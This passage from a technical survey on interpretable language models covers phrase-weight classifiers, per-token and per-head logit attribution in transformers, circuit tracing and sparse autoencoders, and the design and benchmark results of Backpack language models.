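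In neural versions, which Gao and colleagues describe in their survey, a small network computes each fᵢ or fᵢⱼ, so a term can take almost any shape while remaining separate from the others. This helps when the feature is an age or a temperature, but does little for words. If xᵢ records only whether "good" is present, fᵢ has two possible values, and a single weight captures the difference between them. Similarly, a pairwise function of two words adds only one number beyond the single-word terms, which applies when both words are present. Making a sum over text more expressive therefore requires more features, usually longer phrases.

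Phrases bring back the problem of sparse data. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* that a modest vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences. In one of their datasets, which contains sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word sequences in the training text occur only once. A model that learns a separate weight for each sequence will mostly learn noise.

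Their solution takes the weights from a large language model. During training, the method passes each phrase separately through BERT to get a vector φ(xᵢ), adds up the vectors of all the phrases in the text, and fits a single weight vector w to the result:

score = β + w · Σᵢ φ(xᵢ).

Rearranging the sum makes each phrase contribute a single number, w · φ(xᵢ). After training, the program stores these numbers in a dictionary and discards BERT. To classify a text, it looks up the phrases' numbers and adds them. BERT has to process each phrase separately, because if it processed the whole sentence at once, each phrase's representation would depend on the others.

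The journal version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023), calls the method Aug-Linear and tests it on four sets of short texts. The table gives the percentage of test texts each model classified correctly.

| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | SST2 (film reviews) | Emotion (tweets) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
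| Ordinary phrase weights | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT vectors, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |

Aug-Linear closes nearly half of the average gap between ordinary phrase weights and BERT. The second row suggests where the gain comes from, since BERT's vectors for single words are no better on average than ordinary phrase weights. The large model helps by supplying reliable numbers for phrases that the training set contains once or not at all. (Singh and colleagues also report that Aug-Linear outperforms GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. But GPT-J had no training on these tasks, whereas they had tuned the BERT behind Aug-Linear on each dataset.)

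The phrase weights are also plausible. In a model with one- and two-word phrases, "not" and "bad" both have negative weights, while "not bad" has a positive one. A sum over single words can't capture this interaction. The weights had a rank correlation of 0.63 with scores that people gave the same phrases, compared with 0.39 for ordinary phrase weights. Singh and colleagues also used BERT's vectors to calculate weights for three-word phrases that the model had never trained on, such as "not very amusing", and the correlation was 0.71.

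Adding up evidence is often enough for easy texts. When a program used Aug-Linear for the half of the texts on which Aug-Linear was most confident and BERT for the rest, accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. The dictionary of weights explains every classification exactly, but it doesn't explain why "without resorting" has a positive weight. That weight comes from BERT, whose workings are hard to interpret. These tasks also have only two to six possible answers, whereas a next-word model of the same kind would need a weight for every phrase paired with every token in the vocabulary.

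### Counting again, with more text

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) returned to counts in *Infini-gram*, building an n-gram model from 5 trillion tokens with no limit on n. The program finds the longest sequence at the end of a context that also occurs in the collection, then counts which tokens follow it there. A table of all such counts would be too large to store, so the program uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text, and counts on demand within milliseconds. The most frequent continuation matched the actual next token of human-written text 47% of the time. Averaging the model's probabilities with those of a neural language model gave considerably lower perplexity than the neural model alone.

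Counts help little when the end of the context doesn't appear in the collection. *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a search of the context itself. The method imitates induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A small neural network compares the end of the context with earlier passages, and the words that followed similar passages become candidates for the next word. This improved next-word accuracy by up to 26 percentage points over earlier interpretable models.

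Neither model is log-linear. They obtain probabilities by dividing counts or by mixing several such estimates, and the logarithm of a mixture is not a sum with one term for each estimate. Infini-gram also gives zero probability to every token that never followed the matched text, so its log p cannot be treated as a single feature. The models are still readable in that a user can see the passages behind a prediction, but they do not assign each word a contribution. In Infini-gram, changing a word inside the matched stretch usually changes which passages are used, and changing an earlier word has no effect unless it makes a longer match possible. In the model of Kim and colleagues, changing an earlier passage can also add or remove candidates.

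### Where fixed contributions fail

A word with a fixed contribution pushes the prediction the same way in every context, but a word's effect often depends on the words around it. The "not good" example showed this for sentiment scores, and the same is true of next-word prediction. Adding "not" before "good" in "The film was good, so we" should make "left" more likely relative to "stayed", while adding it before "bad" in "The film was bad, so we" should do the opposite. Position matrices do not help, because "good" and "bad" occupy the same position.

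A feature for "not bad" handles that phrase, and a similar approach works for fixed expressions. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) observe that the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" do not easily combine into "Air Canada". They find such phrases automatically so that each can have its own vector. But negation combines freely with other words, so "not bad", "not at all bad" and "nobody thought it was bad" would each need a feature, and the longer ones are too rare to learn from counts. Aug-Linear can estimate their weights, but someone must first choose a maximum phrase length.

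Word order causes the same problem. "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are" and "The cabinet near the keys" by "is", but a continuous bag of words has to make identical predictions for them. A trigram model uses only the last two words and favors the wrong verb in both. The log-bilinear model can distinguish these two by position, but it has trouble when changing one small word changes the grammar. In "He found the keys near the cabinet", replacing "near" with "but" changes the correct next verb from "are" to "is". With "key" and "cabinets", the same replacement changes it from "is" to "are". "But" would have to favor "is" in the first case and "are" in the second, the same difficulty as with "not".

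Over longer distances, fixed contributions can convey a document's topic but little of its structure. Rosenfeld gives the example of "attorney" as a trigger for "investigation", in a sentence where an attorney's office "launched an investigation". The trigger raises the probability of "investigation" at every later position in the document. But "launched an" already predicts the word well where it occurs, so the trigger adds little there and makes the predictions worse everywhere else.

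Rosenfeld also cites a measurement of how well a single earlier word predicts the next one. A model that used only the preceding word had a perplexity of 83 on its training text. Using only the word five places back gave 139, and 1,000 places back, where no real connection should remain, gave 141. He concludes that information from the distant past exists but is spread thinly. But the measurement covers one word at a time, so it misses information that only combinations of words provide. In the sentence about the keys, the verb depends on "keys" only because "near" makes "the cabinet" part of the description of the keys. For a sum over words to reflect this, the weight on "keys" would have to depend on the rest of the sentence.

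## Can a trained transformer be split into per-token contributions afterwards?

A transformer combines most of its intermediate results by adding them, and its attention weights depend on the context, as the sentence about the keys requires. An ordinary trained model therefore contains an exact sum, but its terms come from layers and attention heads, most of which have already mixed information from many tokens. Methods that split the sum further, into per-token contributions, either hold part of the model fixed or give only an approximation.

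### Contributions of layers and attention heads

Because each attention layer and feed-forward step adds its output to its input, the vector at any position is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. After L layers it is

x = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L,

where x₀ is the embedding of the token at that position, aₗ is the output of attention in layer l, and mₗ is the output of the feed-forward step. An attention layer's parallel averages come from separate heads, and Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut the matrix that combines them into a block for each head, so aₗ is itself a sum over heads.

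If we ignore normalisation, the logit of a candidate y is e_y · x. Because x is a sum and the inner product distributes over sums, the embedding, every head and every feed-forward step each add their own amount to the logit. Researchers call this list of amounts direct logit attribution. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the list has 157 entries: 144 for the heads, 12 for the feed-forward steps and one for the embedding.

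The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which uses the same running total but stops partway. It multiplies the total after some layer by the output matrix to show which tokens the model would favour if it ended there. The difference between two successive readings is the contribution of the layer in between. Treating a reading as the model's provisional guess is an interpretation, however, because later layers also take that vector as input, and parts of it may be useful to them but unrelated to the next token. Elhage and colleagues prefer to study the separate terms.

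Normalisation complicates both methods. Before a transformer applies the output matrix, it subtracts the mean of x from each entry and divides the result by the standard deviation of the entries. The subtraction is linear, but the division isn't, because every term of the sum affects the standard deviation. Researchers usually compute the divisor once, for the complete sum, and divide every term by it. The terms then still add up to the logit, apart from a learned constant, but subtracting one of them no longer gives the logit the model would produce without it.

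A two-dimensional example shows this, using a simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length. Let the total be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the candidate's output vector be (1, 1). The logit is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4, and a head that supplied (3, 0) is assigned a contribution of 3/5 = 0.6. Without that head, the total is (0, 4), its length is 4, and the logit is 1.0, so the logit falls by 0.4 rather than 0.6. The divisor is the same for all candidates, so it works like a temperature. It leaves each term's share of a log-odds unchanged, but removing a term changes the divisor and so rescales all the others.

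Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this error in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared each head's attributed contribution to the correct next token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output before the last normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30–66%).

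### Removing the normalisation

The error disappears if the divisor is a constant. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), Heimersheim described the normalising layers as a long-standing obstacle to this kind of analysis and proposed removing them by fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each standard deviation with its average over a batch of text. Replacing them all at once damages the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little between replacements. They also added a loss term that penalised variation in the standard deviation across positions.

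Removing normalisation made the models slightly worse at prediction. On text of the kind used for the extra training, the largest model had a loss of 2.505 without normalisation, against 2.480 for a copy that kept normalisation and received the same extra training. Perplexity was about 2.6% higher for the largest model and about 7% higher for the smallest. Longer training did not close the gap.

The largest model without normalisation did much worse on the Pile, a more varied collection, where its average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original. The median losses were close (1.09 and 1.01), so a tiny number of sequences must account for the difference, and the model was extremely overconfident on those. When the researchers left out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the extra training text, such as control characters, the average fell to 2.40. Normalisation may therefore matter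 little for ordinary text but still prevent extreme logits on unfamiliar input.

In GPT-2 Small without normalisation, the error of direct logit attribution was 0%, as the algebra requires. It was 58% in a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation, so the improvement came from removing normalisation rather than from the training. Baroni and colleagues also tried attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an internal value changed. Contrary to what others had expected, removing normalisation did not significantly improve it, presumably because attention and the feed-forward steps cause most of its error. The exact contributions describe the new model, and the researchers advise caution in using it as a stand-in for the original GPT-2, since the two are similar inside but not identical.

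Even an exact attribution measures only what an attention head adds to the logit directly. A head in the third layer may add almost nothing directly to any logit and still determine the prediction, because later layers use its output.

### From heads to tokens

Elhage and colleagues simplified the transformer to get from per-head contributions to per-token ones. They left out the feed-forward steps, ignored normalisation in the mathematics, and let positional information affect only the attention weights. With no layers, such a model computes its logits by multiplying the current token's embedding by the output matrix. The logits depend only on that token, so the model can at best reproduce the statistics of word pairs.

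With one attention layer, the logit of y at position i is

e_y · x_i + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (e_y · Mₕ xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the embedding of the token at position j, Aʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h gives to position j, and Mₕ is the product of the head's value matrix and its output block. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers to get this formula. They call this path expansion because each term follows one path from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which often encodes word-pair statistics that don't follow from general rules, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

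The number e_y · Mₕ xⱼ depends only on an earlier token and a candidate, so it is as fixed as a contribution in Mnih and Hinton's log-bilinear model. Only the attention weight multiplying it varies with the context. If an analyst records the attention weights from one run on a text and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, which gives an exact list of per-token contributions for that text.

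With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head has 2.5 billion of these fixed numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights. The largest entries are still informative, and some reveal mistakes. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The head multiplies an attention weight, which depends on "keep" and the current word, by a number that depends on "keep" and the candidate next word, so it can't represent which current word goes with which candidate.

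A second layer multiplies the number of paths, since information can pass through a head in each layer or skip either layer. With 12 heads per layer, two layers have 13² = 169 paths, and twelve layers have 13¹², or about 23 trillion. Every path is still linear in the tokens if the attention weights are held fixed.

Holding the attention weights fixed hides more in a deeper model, however. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again. An induction head then gives a large weight to "Dursley", the token that followed the first "Mr", and raises its logit. It does so only because a head in the first layer had already added information at that position about the preceding token, "Mr". If the first "Mr" had been "Aunt", this mechanism would not have picked out "Dursley". Yet the expanded sum attributes the increase to "Dursley" alone, not to the first "Mr".

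The feed-forward steps are a harder obstacle because they contain a nonlinear function, so path expansion can't pass through them as it does through attention with fixed weights. They also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues could still read how the last feed-forward step's units affect the logits, because that effect is linear, but they call their lack of progress on the rest a major weakness of their work.

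### Why a repeated word defeats an additive model

With fixed attention weights, the contributions hold for one text and have to be computed again for the next. One might still hope that some transformer behaves like a log-linear model over words, with a single table of contributions for all texts. Leemann and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer cannot. They consider the log-odds F between two answers, which could be "positive" and "negative" for a review or "she" and "he" for a next word. An additive model has the form

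F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ(tᵢ),

so each token may even have a different weight at each position.

The proof uses a text that consists of k copies of one word, say "perfect". All copies have the same embedding and hence the same value vector v. They also receive the same matching score s, so the softmax gives each of them the weight

exp(s) / (k exp(s)) = 1/k.

The attention output is the average of k identical vectors, so it is k · (1/k) · v = v for every k. The model adds v to the embedding of "perfect", which doesn't depend on k either. The rest of the model therefore receives the same input for every k, so F is the same. In the additive model, going from j − 1 copies to j changes F by wⱼ("perfect"). If that weight is not zero for some j ≥ 2, the two models give different values of F for some k.

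Extra heads and layers do not help. Each head still computes an average of identical vectors. The first layer therefore produces the same vector at every position, independent of k, so the second layer also receives identical vectors. The only exceptions among additive functions are constants and functions that depend on the first token alone.

The argument assumes that the model has no information about position. Real transformers have it, so the copies are no longer identical. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward step would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that the number of sequences grows far too quickly for any realistic network. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a network need not store sequences one by one if a simple rule covers them all. BERT, for example, puts a special marker at the start of every text. If the marker has a value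 vector of zero and gets as much attention as each word, the average over k copies is v · k/(k + 1), which depends on k. The feed-forward step would then have to turn 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 into 1, 2 and 3, which it could do approximately over a limited range of lengths. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a practical transformer could come close to an additive model, and experiments would have to show whether trained ones do.

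Leemann and colleagues made up a language of ten words with weights between −1.5 and 1.5, generated texts of about 15 words, and drew a label for each text from the log-odds that the weights implied. The correct rule was thus exactly additive. They trained feed-forward networks, BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) on these data and then tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The feed-forward networks' scores rose with the number of copies, roughly as they should. The transformers' scores hardly changed, and more layers made no difference. The test is a severe one, because only one word in twenty of the training text was "perfect" and long runs of it would almost never have occurred. But a BERT with four layers already departed from additivity on texts of two words:

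| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

Given the first two rows, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position, so it would score "worst perfect" the same as "worst", at −2.6. BERT's score for "worst perfect" is close to the average of the two words' separate scores.

### A value and an importance for each token

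That averaging suggested a different kind of explanation. The Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, gives every token t two numbers, a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and approximates the transformer's log-odds by

F = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

SLALOM gives each token a value, which is the score of a text containing only that token, and an importance, which determines how much the token counts when others are present. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importances, SLALOM gives "worst perfect" a score of −0.05, close to BERT's 0.0. In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but so little importance that almost any other word outweighed it.

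If a model followed this formula exactly, 2V − 1 runs would be enough to recover the value and importance of every token in a vocabulary of size V. Single-token texts would give the V values, and V − 1 pairs would give the differences in importance. Adding a constant to every importance doesn't change the formula's output, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances. Recovering the numbers from so few runs is numerically unstable in practice, so they fit the values and importances to thousands of the model's outputs instead.

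SLALOM is a sum with fixed terms and context-dependent weights, but its weights are very restricted. The ratio of two tokens' weights, exp(s(t) − s(t′)), is the same in every text. Because the weights add up to 1, the score always lies between the lowest and highest token values in the text. SLALOM therefore cannot reproduce the earlier "not good" example, where the pair scores −1.5, because a weighted average of 2.0 for "good" and −0.5 for "not" cannot be lower than −0.5. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

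For real reviews, the researchers fitted SLALOM separately to each text, using versions with up to five tokens deleted. They then used the fitted values to predict how the transformer's score would change when up to ten random tokens were deleted. The squared error was up to 70% lower than the best competing method's. Both the fitting and the test use random deletions from the same text, which favours methods fitted this way, though LIME, an older method that fits a linear model to similar deletions, did not get the same benefit. SLALOM's advantage is in predicting the size of an effect, since it did only about as well as Shapley values in tests that delete or insert the most important tokens first, where only the ranking matters.

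The advantage also varies between transformers. For a one-layer BERT trained on the ten-word language, SLALOM's squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.26 for a linear model. For a two-layer GPT-2 trained on the same language, SLALOM's error was 0.22 and the linear model's was 0.25.

Approximate numbers can still be useful. In a BERT trained on film reviews, SLALOM assigned strongly negative values to words that express no clear opinion, such as "somehow", "anyway" and "surprised". Leemann and colleagues made four small edits to a positive review, such as adding some of these words, and BERT classified it as negative although its content was essentially the same.

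### Splitting the computation on a single text

SLALOM is fitted to a model's outputs. Another approach tracks each token's contribution through the model's own computation. At the start, the vector at each position comes from a single token. If each vector at some layer is a sum of parts, one for each token in the text, the analyst can apply attention to each token's parts separately, because attention with its weights held at their actual values takes a weighted sum of vectors. The same is true of normalisation with a fixed divisor. DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) is one of the methods that propagate per-token parts through the network in a similar way.

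The feed-forward step needs a rule for dividing the output of a nonlinear function. A simple rule is to multiply each part of a unit's input by the ratio of the unit's output to its input, so that the parts always add up exactly to the output. For example, a unit might output its input if positive and zero otherwise. If "nurse" supplies 3 and "said" supplies −1, the input and output are both 2, so the ratio is 1 and the parts don't change. If "good" supplies 1 and "not" supplies −2, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so both words get a contribution of 0. But deleting "not" would raise the output to 1. The split correctly shows where the numbers came from on this text, but it does not show that "not" switched the unit off.

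Leemann and colleagues make the related criticism that methods that decompose the architecture give no explicit rule for predicting how the model will respond to a change in the text, so it is unclear how to check their fidelity. They add that someone has to adapt the method to each new architecture.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the feed-forward steps with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce the output of every step from the residual stream. For a language model with 18 layers, the transcoder has up to 10 million units, called features. Training encourages nearly all of them to be zero, and about a hundred are active at each token. An active feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the output of its own layer, and it can add further vectors at later layers. Many features respond to something a person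 can describe, such as text inside an acronym.

When the researchers replaced the language model's feed-forward steps with these features, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy prompts that the original got right with at least 80% confidence. This was too inaccurate for explaining individual predictions, so they corrected the model for each prompt. They held the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed at the values recorded from the original model, and at every layer and position they added an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt by construction.

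Within it, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of feature a to feature b is the activation of a times a weight that is constant for this prompt. The logits are sums of the same kind. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold below which a feature is zero, so as long as the same features stay active, one could trace the contributions back to the tokens. Part of a logit would still be attributed to the error terms, because the analysis does not explain where they come from.

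One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letters of those words to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that, like the first "Mr" in "Mr Dursley", it works mainly by affecting where attention goes. The graph leaves out this effect because it includes the information attention moves between positions but not why attention moves it.

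The published graphs also leave out much of the exact sum. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, and the usual pruning removes about nine tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. It matters more whether the corrected model responds to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They report that changing features in the original model had effects that were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for models with public weights, also says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

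### Do the features belong to the model?

Circuit tracing depends on features that a second network has learned. The more common way to find such features is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a model's internal vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder chooses the entries and their weights, and its decoder holds the vectors. If people can label the entries, the last hidden state and the logits can each be written as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus a reconstruction error.

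*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with baselines whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. When reconstructed vectors replaced the language model's own, its predictions worsened only modestly more with the frozen baselines than with fully trained autoencoders. Another baseline, whose decoder vectors could move only slightly from their random starting points, closely matched trained autoencoders of the standard type and sometimes did better. In a test of how well the five most useful features identify a labelled property of the text, the frozen baselines were only 3–8% behind.

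These results show that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the trained features are meaningful, since a dictionary of nearly random vectors achieves it too. The features may still be meaningful, but as with "Burkina" and "Faso", we can't tell from the total which list of terms is right. Changing a feature in the original model and observing the effect, as Ameisen and colleagues do, is a more demanding test. Their transcoders differ from the autoencoders in this comparison, so we can't infer from these results how they would perform against their own random baselines.

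## How does a Backpack language model work?

The Backpack of Hewitt and colleagues learns a dictionary of several fixed vectors for each token during ordinary next-token training. The weighted sum of these vectors fully accounts for every logit. The model also contains an entire transformer, but it only computes the weights. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead learn their dictionaries from a finished model, so an error term remains, and it is hard to show that the entries belong to the model. The name "Backpack" plays on "bag of words" because a backpack is a more orderly bag, and the model's weights depend on word order.

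### Sense vectors

Each token x in the vocabulary has k sense vectors, C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ. Hewitt and colleagues use k = 16 in most of their models, and each vector in their largest model has 768 entries. The word "sense" is used loosely here, because the vectors don't correspond to dictionary meanings.

Learning every sense vector separately would take 50,257 × 16 × 768 parameters, or about 618 million, five times as many as in the transformer that computes the weights. The Backpack therefore computes a token's sense vectors from its embedding. It normalises the embedding and passes it through two feed-forward networks, the second of which outputs 16 vectors of 768 numbers each. All tokens share these networks, which have about 46 million parameters. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this sharing may be why sense vectors with the same index play similar roles for many words.

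The calculation of a token's vectors includes normalisation and nonlinear functions, the two obstacles to splitting an ordinary transformer's output into per-token contributions. They are not a problem here because their input is a single token, so "nurse" has the same 16 vectors in every text. After training, one could compute all the vectors once, store them and discard the networks that produced them.

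### Contextualization weights

The weights take three steps. First, a transformer processes the embeddings of the context and outputs a vector hᵢ at each position i, which depends on the tokens up to and including i. Second, for each sense index ℓ, two learned matrices Q and K give every pair of positions a score:

sₗᵢⱼ = (Qₗ hᵢ) · (Kₗ hⱼ).

Third, a softmax over the positions j ≤ i turns the scores into weights αₗᵢⱼ, which are never negative and add up to 1 for each sense index.

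An attention layer begins the same way. It would then average value vectors computed from the hⱼ, which already mix information from many tokens. The Backpack averages the sense vectors of the tokens themselves:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ.

The logits are E oᵢ, where the output matrix E is also the embedding table. If e_y is the row of E for candidate y, its logit is

Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ (e_y · C(xⱼ)ₗ).

The longest context in these experiments is 512 tokens, which gives 512 × 16 = 8,192 terms for each logit. The number in brackets depends only on a context token, a sense index and a candidate, and the context determines its weight in the sum.

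The model applies the softmax separately to each of the 16 sense indices, so the weights for each index add up to 1 and all the weights at a position add up to 16. "Nurse" can receive a weight of 0.6 for its tenth sense and almost none for its other senses. But the model can't switch a sense index off, because that index's total weight of 1 must be divided among the available tokens. At the first position of a text, only one token is available, so all 16 weights are 1 and the model predicts from the unweighted sum of that token's sense vectors.

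The Backpack has no normalisation between oᵢ and the logits, so it avoids the error that normalisation causes in direct logit attribution. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) checked this on the model that Hewitt and colleagues released. The contributions added up to the logits with a relative error of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error.

Leaving out the normalisation makes training less stable. Sun and Hewitt (2023) found in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* that their Backpacks were harder to train than transformers. Because nothing limits the size of oᵢ, a batch of poor-quality text could change the sense vectors drastically and make the gradients explode.

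### One edit in two contexts

Suppose one sense vector of "nurse" adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "she" against "he" when its weight is 1, and an editor halves the vector to weaken this association. The following table shows the effect in two contexts, where the sense has weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The numbers are invented, and all other terms are assumed to cancel.

| Weight | Contribution before | Odds of "she" to "he" | Contribution after | Odds of "she" to "he" |
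|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The edit reduces the log-odds by 0.6 in the first context and 0.2 in the second. Each reduction is 1.0 (half of the original 2.0) multiplied by the weight in that context. If other words had added 0.5 in favour of "he", the log-odds in the first context would fall from 0.7 to 0.1, again by 0.6. The editor therefore knows the direction of the change in every context before running the model, and needs only the weight to calculate its size.

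This works because the transformer that computes the weights takes the embeddings as input and never uses the sense vectors, so halving a sense vector does not change any of the weights. The effects of editing the embedding of "nurse" would be much harder to predict. The sense networks and the transformer both use the embedding, and it is also a row of the output matrix. The edit would therefore change the sense vectors of "nurse", the weights in every text that contains the word, and the score of "nurse" as a candidate next word.

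### Older models as special cases

Word2vec's continuous bag of words is a Backpack with one sense vector per token and equal weights. Setting k = 1, C(x) = v_x and αᵢⱼ = 1/n gives the average of the n context vectors, and the softmax is unchanged.

A single layer of self-attention is also a Backpack, with one sense vector per head:

C(xⱼ)ₗ = Oₗ Vₗ xⱼ.

where Vₗ is the head's value matrix and Oₗ its output block. This gives the sum that Elhage and colleagues obtained for a one-layer transformer, apart from the direct path from the current token. But in that model the weight on an earlier token depends only on the embeddings of that token and the current one, along with their positions. The language models that Hewitt and colleagues trained compute their weights with up to 12 layers below the final query-key step, so a weight can reflect the grammar of the whole sentence. In the sentence about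 the keys near the cabinet, such a network could give "keys" a large weight when "near" follows it and a small one when "but" does.

A Backpack can use a recurrent network instead of a transformer to compute the weights, as Hewitt and colleagues note, but its definition requires the sum to come last. Deep averaging networks, an older design, are not Backpacks because they first average the word vectors and then apply nonlinear layers to the average.

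The Backpack is not a generalized additive model over words and positions, because the other words can change a word's weight and therefore its term. If the weights depended only on position, the terms would be fixed and the model would be additive in the usual sense. Hewitt and colleagues expect that such a model would not be expressive enough for language, and they knew of no neural additive model that anyone had trained as a language model.

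### The 2023 training results

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the English web text used to train GPT-2. For comparison, they also trained a standalone language model with the same transformer design as the one inside each Backpack. Each model trained for 100,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens, or 52 billion tokens in total, roughly five passes through the dataset.

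The next table gives the results. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use distant context to predict the last word of a passage. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered ungrammatical one, and its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | Wikitext perplexity | BLiMP (%) |
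|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack Micro | 40M | 31.5 | 110 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| Transformer Micro | 30M | 34.4 | 201 | 21.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| Backpack Mini | 100M | 23.5 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 76.2 |
| Transformer Mini | 70M | 24.5 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 52.8 | 80.4 |
| Backpack Small | 170M | 20.1 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 76.3 |
| Transformer Small | 124M | 20.2 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 42.2 | 81.9 |

The largest Backpack has practically the same perplexity on OpenWebText as the transformer it is compared with. This was far from certain, because the transformer inside a Backpack can influence the prediction only through non-negative weights on fixed vectors. The Backpack does better than the comparison transformer on LAMBADA and Wikitext.

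The Backpack does worse on grammar, and it compares less favourably as the models get larger. From the smallest model to the largest, the transformers gain 4.1 percentage points on BLiMP and the Backpacks gain 0.7. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixed results curious but do not explain them. The Backpack's advantage in perplexity on OpenWebText also shrinks with size, from 8% to 4% to 0.5%. Three sizes with one run each are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect larger Backpacks to do better than the transformers inside them.

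Increasing the number of sense vectors makes a large difference. Hewitt and colleagues tested this in Mini-sized Backpacks with half the usual training and a smaller sense network.

| Sense vectors per token | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3M | 38.6 |
| 4 | 75.6M | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 24.1 |

The paper's appendix gives the first and last perplexities as 38.5 and 24.0. Going from one vector to four lowers perplexity by about a quarter but adds less than 2% to the parameters, so the extra size can hardly explain the improvement. With a single vector, the context can only change how much a token counts, while having several lets it also change what the token contributes by shifting weight between them. Skianis and colleagues saw the same pattern on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where short training runs with 4, 16 and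 64 senses gave perplexities of 34.6, 30.4 and 28.0.

### What the design costs

In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues compared Backpacks with smaller transformers. The largest Backpack needed 46 million more parameters than its transformer to match it, and it took about 1.4 times as long to process the same text (0.36 seconds against 0.26 for a batch of 32 sequences). The researchers also report that Backpacks take longer to converge.

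The paper's table allows a rough comparison at equal size. The transformers with 70 and 124 million parameters have perplexities of 24.5 and 20.2, so one with 100 million would probably reach about 22. The Backpack of that size has 23.5.

Skianis and colleagues compared a Backpack with a transformer of the same size, 350 million parameters, on OpenWebText. The Backpack had a perplexity of 20.5, and the transformer had 18.0. They also trained further variants with 70 million parameters on WikiText-103 to find out where the difference comes from.

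| Model | Transformer layers | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, same size as the Backpack | 14 | 21.1 |
| Smaller transformer (51M) | 8 | 23.4 |
| Backpack | 8 | 24.6 |
| Backpack with a nonlinear step after the sum | 8 | 24.0 |
| Backpack with signed weights | 8 | 23.5 |

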